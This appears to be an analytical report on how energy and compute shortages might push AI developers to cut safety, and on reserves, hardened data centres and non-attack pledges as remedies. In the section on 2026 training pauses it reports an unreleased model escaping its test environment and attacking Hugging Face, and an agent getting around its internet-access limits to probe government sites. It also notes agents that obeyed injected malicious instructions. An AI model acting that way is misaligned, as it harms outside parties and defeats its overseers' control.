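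Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

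The experiment did not support the main predictions. Participants made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds by about a third, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

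The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. Unlike in an AI race, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. None of the participants suddenly lost resources, as a developer would in an energy shock.

Officials might react more strongly than the participants did, because they would have more at stake. Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

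### When everyone is short

A worldwide shortage could change safety without changing who leads. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens when compute becomes more expensive for everyone. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and a more capable system takes more work to make safe. If every developer cuts both uses of compute to a share k of their former level, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

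k^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Scarcity makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. Halving its compute raises that chance to about 83% if θ is 1.5, but lowers it to about 77% if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI systems, so we can't tell from this model whether a shortage would make a disaster less likely.

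A price shock would probably matter very little, since doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of renting an H100 by only about 7%. A physical shortage could reduce compute much more.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that the effect of resources on safety depends on the number of competing firms. More resources per firm always speed up the arrival of AGI. If there are few firms, they may also use the extra resources to make it safer, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A shortage could then make the eventual system more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous, so a shortage would make it safer. Only a few companies can train frontier models, but nobody knows whether that is below the critical number, which depends on unknown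 quantities such as how much each company values winning.

The strongest reason to expect a shortage to improve safety is that it gives safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If safety advances half as fast as AI does at full speed, then during a four-month stoppage at both firms it advances as far as AI would in two months. But the threshold in this model keeps rising whatever happens to the firms, whereas a real shortage could also slow safety research, which needs chips and electricity too.

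Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium in which the follower races while the leader pauses and waits for it. An energy shock that slowed the follower would let the leader wait longer. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much time a shortage might add. In its scenario, three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts, and treats them as illustrations.

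If the labs had half as much compute for capability research throughout, they would finish about four months later. The delay is short because research speed rises with only the square root of compute and the labs' total compute keeps growing. Using Gan's estimate of how much each month of delay lowers the risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 65% at best. A shortage lasting only a few months would lower it less. The calculation also overstates the benefit of a shortage, because safety research in the model depends on the share of compute a lab gives it, so a shortage does not slow it down.

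A shock to only one lab would delay development even less. In Gan's calibration, when one lab slows down, its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

### How developers divide scarce compute

These calculations assume that a lab keeps dividing its compute the same way during a shortage. A lab under pressure might instead protect training and cut everything else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that capability research gets 50% of a lab's compute, customers 45% and safety research 5%. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Managers at such a company could quickly move chips from safety to other work.

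Labs would gain little by moving compute from safety research to make up for a shortage. A lab that lost a fifth of its compute could recover only a quarter of the loss by ending safety research altogether. In Gan's models, a lab that moved half of its safety compute to capability research would finish about eight days earlier, but its safety knowledge would grow about 15% more slowly. A lab might accept that trade if it thought a rival was only days behind.

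Most of a large cut in computing would have to come from capability research or from service to customers. Customers pay for the computing they use, so a company short of cash may be reluctant to turn them away. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier lab spent at least 73% of its compute spending on things other than serving paying customers, which suggests that there is plenty of research to cut before safety work.

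OpenAI's record shows that safety work can still lose out on compute. In 2023 the company pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on keeping superintelligent AI under control. Jan Leike, who co-led the team doing this work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. This is the clearest sign that companies take scarce compute from safety, but the shortage came from demand for chips, not an energy shock. OpenAI might have broken the promise even with more chips.

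In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and shifted resources. This fits the idea that companies hurry when they fall behind, although in this case the resources came from other planned products.

Chinese developers have been short of advanced chips since 2022, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether shortage leads to rushed deployment. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The chip shortage might explain part of the gap, but so might differences in regulation, staffing and priorities. The US government also had an interest in the result.

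### Crash programmes after 1973

Energy shocks have led governments to hurry energy projects and relax the rules that slow them down. In November 1973, weeks after the Arab oil embargo began, President Nixon announced Project Independence, which aimed to end American reliance on foreign energy by 1980. He wanted to cut the time needed to license and build a nuclear plant from ten years to six. That month he also signed a law limiting court challenges to an oil pipeline across Alaska. A 1974 law let some power plants that switched to coal temporarily exceed air-pollution limits, and delayed stricter car exhaust standards.

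Supporters of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline had been trying to get around the courts since before the 1973 oil embargo, and the Senate had approved the main provision that July. The embargo helped them succeed. An energy shock might similarly help people who already want weaker AI rules get them.

Other responses made people safer. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and gave reactor safety to a separate agency. The government also imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel. Road deaths fell by about 16% that year, partly because people drove less.

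The programmes were also slow. Oil did not flow through the Alaska pipeline until 1977, three years after the producers lifted the embargo on the United States, and in that year the country imported about 40% more oil than in 1973. After a second oil shock in 1979, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was meant to reach 2 million barrels a day by 1992. Congress closed it in 1986, when oil was cheap again and the programme had produced very little fuel. An AI developer facing a shortage of a few months could not expect a government programme to end it in time, so it would still be tempted to cut corners.

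### Emergency energy orders for AI

Since 2025 the US government has used AI's need for electricity to justify similar haste. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That May, the energy secretary began using emergency powers to keep ageing power plants open, and Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the basis of its radiation limits. The nuclear order named AI among the industries that need the power.

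In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for large data centres and their power supplies. The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", on the same day. The plan contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapid expansion of its grid.

These measures show that a shortage of electricity, combined with fear of China, can lead a government to shorten safety and environmental reviews. The measures apply to reactors, power plants and buildings, and none of them reduces the testing an AI model receives. If they succeed, they will also reduce the shortage that might push developers to hurry.

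The government did loosen its oversight of AI models, but for a different reason. On the day he declared the energy emergency, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. He argued that such rules held back American innovation. The race may therefore weaken AI safety rules even without an energy shock.

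### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, during intense competition. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced a wider pause, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

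In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Condon dates the first pause to July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI announced it in August. The same week, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

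The pauses are good evidence that a developer in a close race can stop for safety reasons, but they were short. The first was planned to last two weeks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second from 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so the company kept its revenue.

When OpenAI stopped a training run, it could also use the idle chips for safety work. A developer that lost a fifth of its power would have no spare compute, so every hour of safety testing would delay something else. OpenAI stopped because its own models had misbehaved in public, whereas a fuel cutoff would not alert a developer to problems with its models and might give it a reason to hurry.

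The pauses do not contradict the race models either. A firm can stop with little risk of being overtaken if it has a comfortable lead or expects its rivals to stop too. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training after similar incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman supported the idea.

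On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties. He expects it not to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. In a shortage, the auditors might notice that a developer had cut its safety testing to save compute, but the developer would face no penalty under the accord.

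## Whether states should make their computing harder to cut off

Governments can prevent some shortages, and some of the resulting pressure to rush, by making computing harder to cut off. They can store fuel, pay for backup power, spread out factories and data centres, share reserves with allies, or persuade rivals to promise not to attack. Oil importers have the most experience with this, because they have run a shared reserve for half a century.

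### The oil reserve system

After the 1973 oil embargo, the main consuming countries founded the IEA in 1974. Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. A government can hold the oil itself, assign it to a special agency or require companies to hold it, as the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains. It can also keep oil in another country under an agreement that guarantees access. With 90 days of stocks, a country that lost a quarter of its net imports could fill the gap for almost a year.

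When a disruption begins, IEA staff estimate how much oil the market has lost and how much of that spare production and commercial stocks could replace. Members consult within a couple of days. If they agree to act, each contributes in proportion to its share of the members' total oil consumption, even if it buys nothing from the troubled region. The IEA says this system is meant for short disruptions, not for controlling prices.

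Members have not always held the stocks they agreed to hold. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1989), an audit for the US Congress, found that 3 of the 18 net importers had less than 90 days of stocks in January 1988, and that many others lacked 90 days of usable stocks.

The largest test of emergency oil stocks came on 11 March 2026, when all 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels. Their governments held over 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million under government orders (IEA, 2026). The release equalled about 20 days of the supply lost in the Strait of Hormuz, and oil prices still rose nearly 5% that day, according to Pakistan Today's *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026).

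The oil also reached the market slowly. Members had released about 325 million barrels by 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). That averages 1.5 million barrels a day, less than a tenth of what the closure first removed. Members then agreed to release the rest faster and to prioritize diesel. Abnett and Hansen (2026), in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, reported doubts that this amounted to new supply. Days earlier, the G7 countries had promised 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. They did so after President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports if they did not put more on the market, so sharing depended partly on threats even among allies.

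Still, Reuters' *Iran War Triggers Global Race to Build Oil Reserve* (2026) called oil reserves a key stabilising force and forecast that vulnerable countries would buy roughly half a billion barrels to build new reserves. IEA governments had about 1.1 billion barrels left in October. The American reserve is in worse shape. A federal watchdog described it as ageing, shrinking and lacking a target size, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026).

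Asian countries outside the IEA want something similar. In November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed an "Asian version of the IEA" with rules for sharing stocks, AP (2026) reported. AsiaOne's *ASEAN to launch joint oil product stockpiling scheme as early as 2027* (2026) describes a smaller scheme that Southeast Asian governments plan to start from 2027. At first, it would let the Philippines buy fuel in emergencies from stocks held in Indonesia and Thailand.

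### Reserves of gas, helium and chips

A gas reserve would protect computing better than an oil reserve, because gas runs the power plants, but it would be harder to build. Taiwan would need seven or eight times its present storage to hold 90 days of LNG, and countries without suitable rock formations can't store gas cheaply underground.

In September 2026 the IEA called its oil system "not directly applicable to gas" but a useful guide for voluntary gas reserves. IEA's *Governments have opportunities to strengthen natural gas security* lists joint reserves in existing storage, stocks that one country holds for another, and shared purchases of call options, which here are paid-for rights to buy a cargo at an agreed price in an emergency. Options need no new tanks, but they only help if the ship can get through. They would therefore suit a repeat of the Qatari loss better than a blockade of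 Taiwan. An official of the International Gas Union, an industry body, asked in Energyworth Online about reserves, "who pays for it?" Investors in storage want to know that people will still need gas in 15 or 20 years.

Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government in April to stockpile LNG and helium, according to *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas* in Tom's Hardware. Liquid helium boils away within weeks in its shipping containers, so a long-term reserve has to store it underground as a gas. The United States stored helium this way in Texas for decades and sold the site in 2024.

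Chips don't evaporate in storage as liquefied natural gas does, but if the world's compute stock keeps doubling every seven months, a reserve holding 10% of it today would hold about 3% a year from now. At $2.40 per chip-hour, leaving a million H100s idle for that year would also forgo $21 billion of computing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had replaced power as the tightest limit on AI companies, so developers would want the chips held in storage. South Korea announced in 2025 that it would secure 10,000 AI chips, but it planned to use them rather than store them (Fortune, 2025).

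A government could instead pay for the right to use working chips in an emergency, much as American airlines commit aircraft that the military can call up. In a 2026 letter, OpenAI compared its proposal that the US government secure "strategic compute" in advance to the country's oil reserve. OpenAI sells compute, so it would benefit from the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists raised another difficulty, with ordinary chips, alongside a 2025 proposal for a national reserve. Manufacturers design products around one particular chip, so a reserve of similar ones may not help them.

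Allies could also agree to share compute losses, as IEA members agree to share oil shortages. If one of ten equal members lost a fifth of its compute and all ten shared the loss, each would be 2% short. Sharing compute would not require ships, though a lender under pressure could easily withdraw access. Nobody has set up such a pool, and the nearest proposal covers minerals rather than compute. *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (2025), a Hoover Institution working paper, recommends storing at least 12 months of peacetime demand for the minerals most exposed to Chinese pressure, with some of the stockpile held in allied countries.

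### Backup power, new fabs and bunkers

Backup power is cheap compared with the chips it protects. If generating equipment costs $1,000 per kilowatt, covering one H100 costs about $900, which the operator recovers by avoiding 16 days of outage. Supplying the fuel is harder. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about 15 road tanker loads, so few operators could store a month's supply.

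Protection against a hostile state costs more, and a company that pays for it may fall behind one that doesn't. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* proposes that the US government help developers with energy and permits if they meet strict security requirements. Those requirements would make each site harder to attack, but the proposal covers clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, so each site would also be a more valuable target.

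Moving fabs out of Taiwan takes longer than these other measures, but it addresses the largest risk. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be in Arizona. If that capacity kept running and its chips could be packaged there too, a six-month halt in Taiwan would leave the world's compute stock about 31% below trend instead of 45%.

The UAE is the first country to redesign a large AI project because of actual attacks. Besides splitting up its Abu Dhabi campus, officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling, according to The Straits Times. They might also put some data centres underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported similar thinking about Dubai's new airport. Nobody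 has published the cost or the delay. The plans are consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's point that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, since only part of the project would go underground.

### Promises not to attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks on civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that serves both banks and an air force may therefore be a lawful target, although the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians.

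Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that. Article 56 does not cover gas and coal plants. China has joined the protocol, but the United States and Iran signed without ratifying it, and Israel never signed.

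A secret attack on an AI project would be hard to justify under the protocol. The attacker would have to argue that destroying a model still in training would bring a definite military advantage at the time, when the fear is usually about what the model might do later. In peacetime the United Nations Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

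The rule against cyberattacks is weaker. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that in peacetime a state should not knowingly conduct or support cyber operations that violate its legal obligations and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly endorsed their report, and governments reaffirmed the norm in 2021. But the norm is voluntary, and hackers blacked out part of western Ukraine five months after the report. Each government also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain gave data centres that status in 2024. If other governments did the same for their AI sites, the covert cyberattacks that MAIM relies on would break the norm.

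India and Pakistan have the best record of keeping such a promise. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and the agreement took effect in 1991. They have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates every 1 January from 1992 through 2026, including after the fighting in 1999 and May 2025.

Some of the reasons for this success would not carry over to AI. Radiation from a wrecked reactor could drift back across the attacker's border, whereas damage to a data centre would stay local. Neither country expects the other's power reactors to decide their rivalry, and the commitment problem is much worse when breaking a promise could stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage. The lists would still be useful, because a government would have to declare a site to protect it, and its rival would learn where to look.

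### How the four views judge the measures

Few writers have assessed all these measures, so the table applies each view's reasoning to them.

| Measure | AI can outbid everyone | Shocks push rivals to fight | Shared dependence restrains | Vulnerability keeps the peace (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and helium stocks | Useful in a physical shortage | Good, since they buy time | Good, if countries keep trading | Acceptable |
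| On-site power | Companies will buy it anyway | Good | Makes little difference | Bad at frontier sites |
| Fabs outside Taiwan | Expensive insurance | Good once built | Bad, since they weaken the silicon shield | Makes little difference |
| Dispersed or buried data centres | Rarely worth the cost | Good once built | Makes little difference | Bad |
| Shared reserves | Markets do most of the work | Good, especially if rivals join | Good | Good for fuel, bad for frontier compute |
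| Promise not to attack AI sites | Makes little difference | Good if believable | Good | Bad |

### Whether protection calms rivals or alarms them

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to protect the data centres themselves. Those who fear preventive war want to reduce how much a cutoff could weaken a state. In the earlier example, with even odds and a future worth four times the present, a state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 12.5 percentage points. If losing its data centres would lower that chance by 20 points, protecting half of them could reduce the drop to 10, which is too small to make the state fight.

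MAIM's supporters can argue the opposite from the same bunkers. In the earlier calculation, a state that would lose as much in an attack as it would gain by succeeding keeps racing unless sabotage works more than half the time. Protection that cut sabotage's chance of working from 60% to 30% would make racing worthwhile for that state.

Cold War arms control gives some support to each side. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, because a country that could shield itself might be less afraid to strike first. Yet both went on hardening their missile silos, which made retaliation more certain and a surprise attack less attractive. On Michael Mazarr's argument, an AI project is like a silo, which a state must be sure of keeping, whereas on Hendrycks and Khoja's it is closer to a weapon protected by missile defences.

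A rival that expects a target to become invulnerable has a reason to strike before the work is finished, and this danger affects both positions. For example, when Iran was moving uranium enrichment into a mountain at Fordow, Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned in 2012 that the programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity". The United States bombed Fordow in 2025, so digging didn't prevent an attack, although it came 13 years after the warning and many other things influenced the decision. Large AI bunkers would take years to build, and their construction would be visible from space.

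Supporters of protection can answer that two governments could harden their data centres while letting each other inspect what the chips were doing. That would remove the fear of being cut off without hiding a bid for dominance. MAIM's supporters would reply that inspection deters nobody if the inspector can't act on what it finds. The inspecting government could threaten to cut trade or end alliances instead, but a government that thought itself months from superintelligence might ignore such threats.

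As with MAIM in general, much depends on whether a project could gain a decisive lead within months or only over years. Governments don't know which is true, so they have good reason to begin with measures that make sense either way.

### Measures all four views could accept

Stocks of fuel, helium and spare transformers for public grids and chip factories come closest to satisfying everyone. They help in a physical shortage and give a frightened government more time before it must act. Countries would still trade, and MAIM doesn't depend on stopping Taiwan's fabs, because its targets are particular data centres. But a large reserve also helps an aggressor withstand sanctions, so a sudden build-up can look like preparation for war. Building the stocks gradually and publishing their size would reduce that suspicion.

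A promise not to attack nuclear power stations or public grids in peacetime should also be acceptable. MAIM's supporters would give up some broader threats they might want to make late in a crisis, but they could still threaten the AI project, and attacks on a public grid mostly harm households. They would not support a promise that also covered AI sites.

Governments could also agree to talk quickly about outages. The IEA already has energy-security hotlines with partner countries that include China, and it ran a joint emergency exercise with China in Ningbo in 2015. A similar hotline for large power failures at data centres would help a government tell an accident from sabotage. The caller might lie, so the hotline would help most when the cause was a storm or a faulty transformer and both sides could check the evidence.
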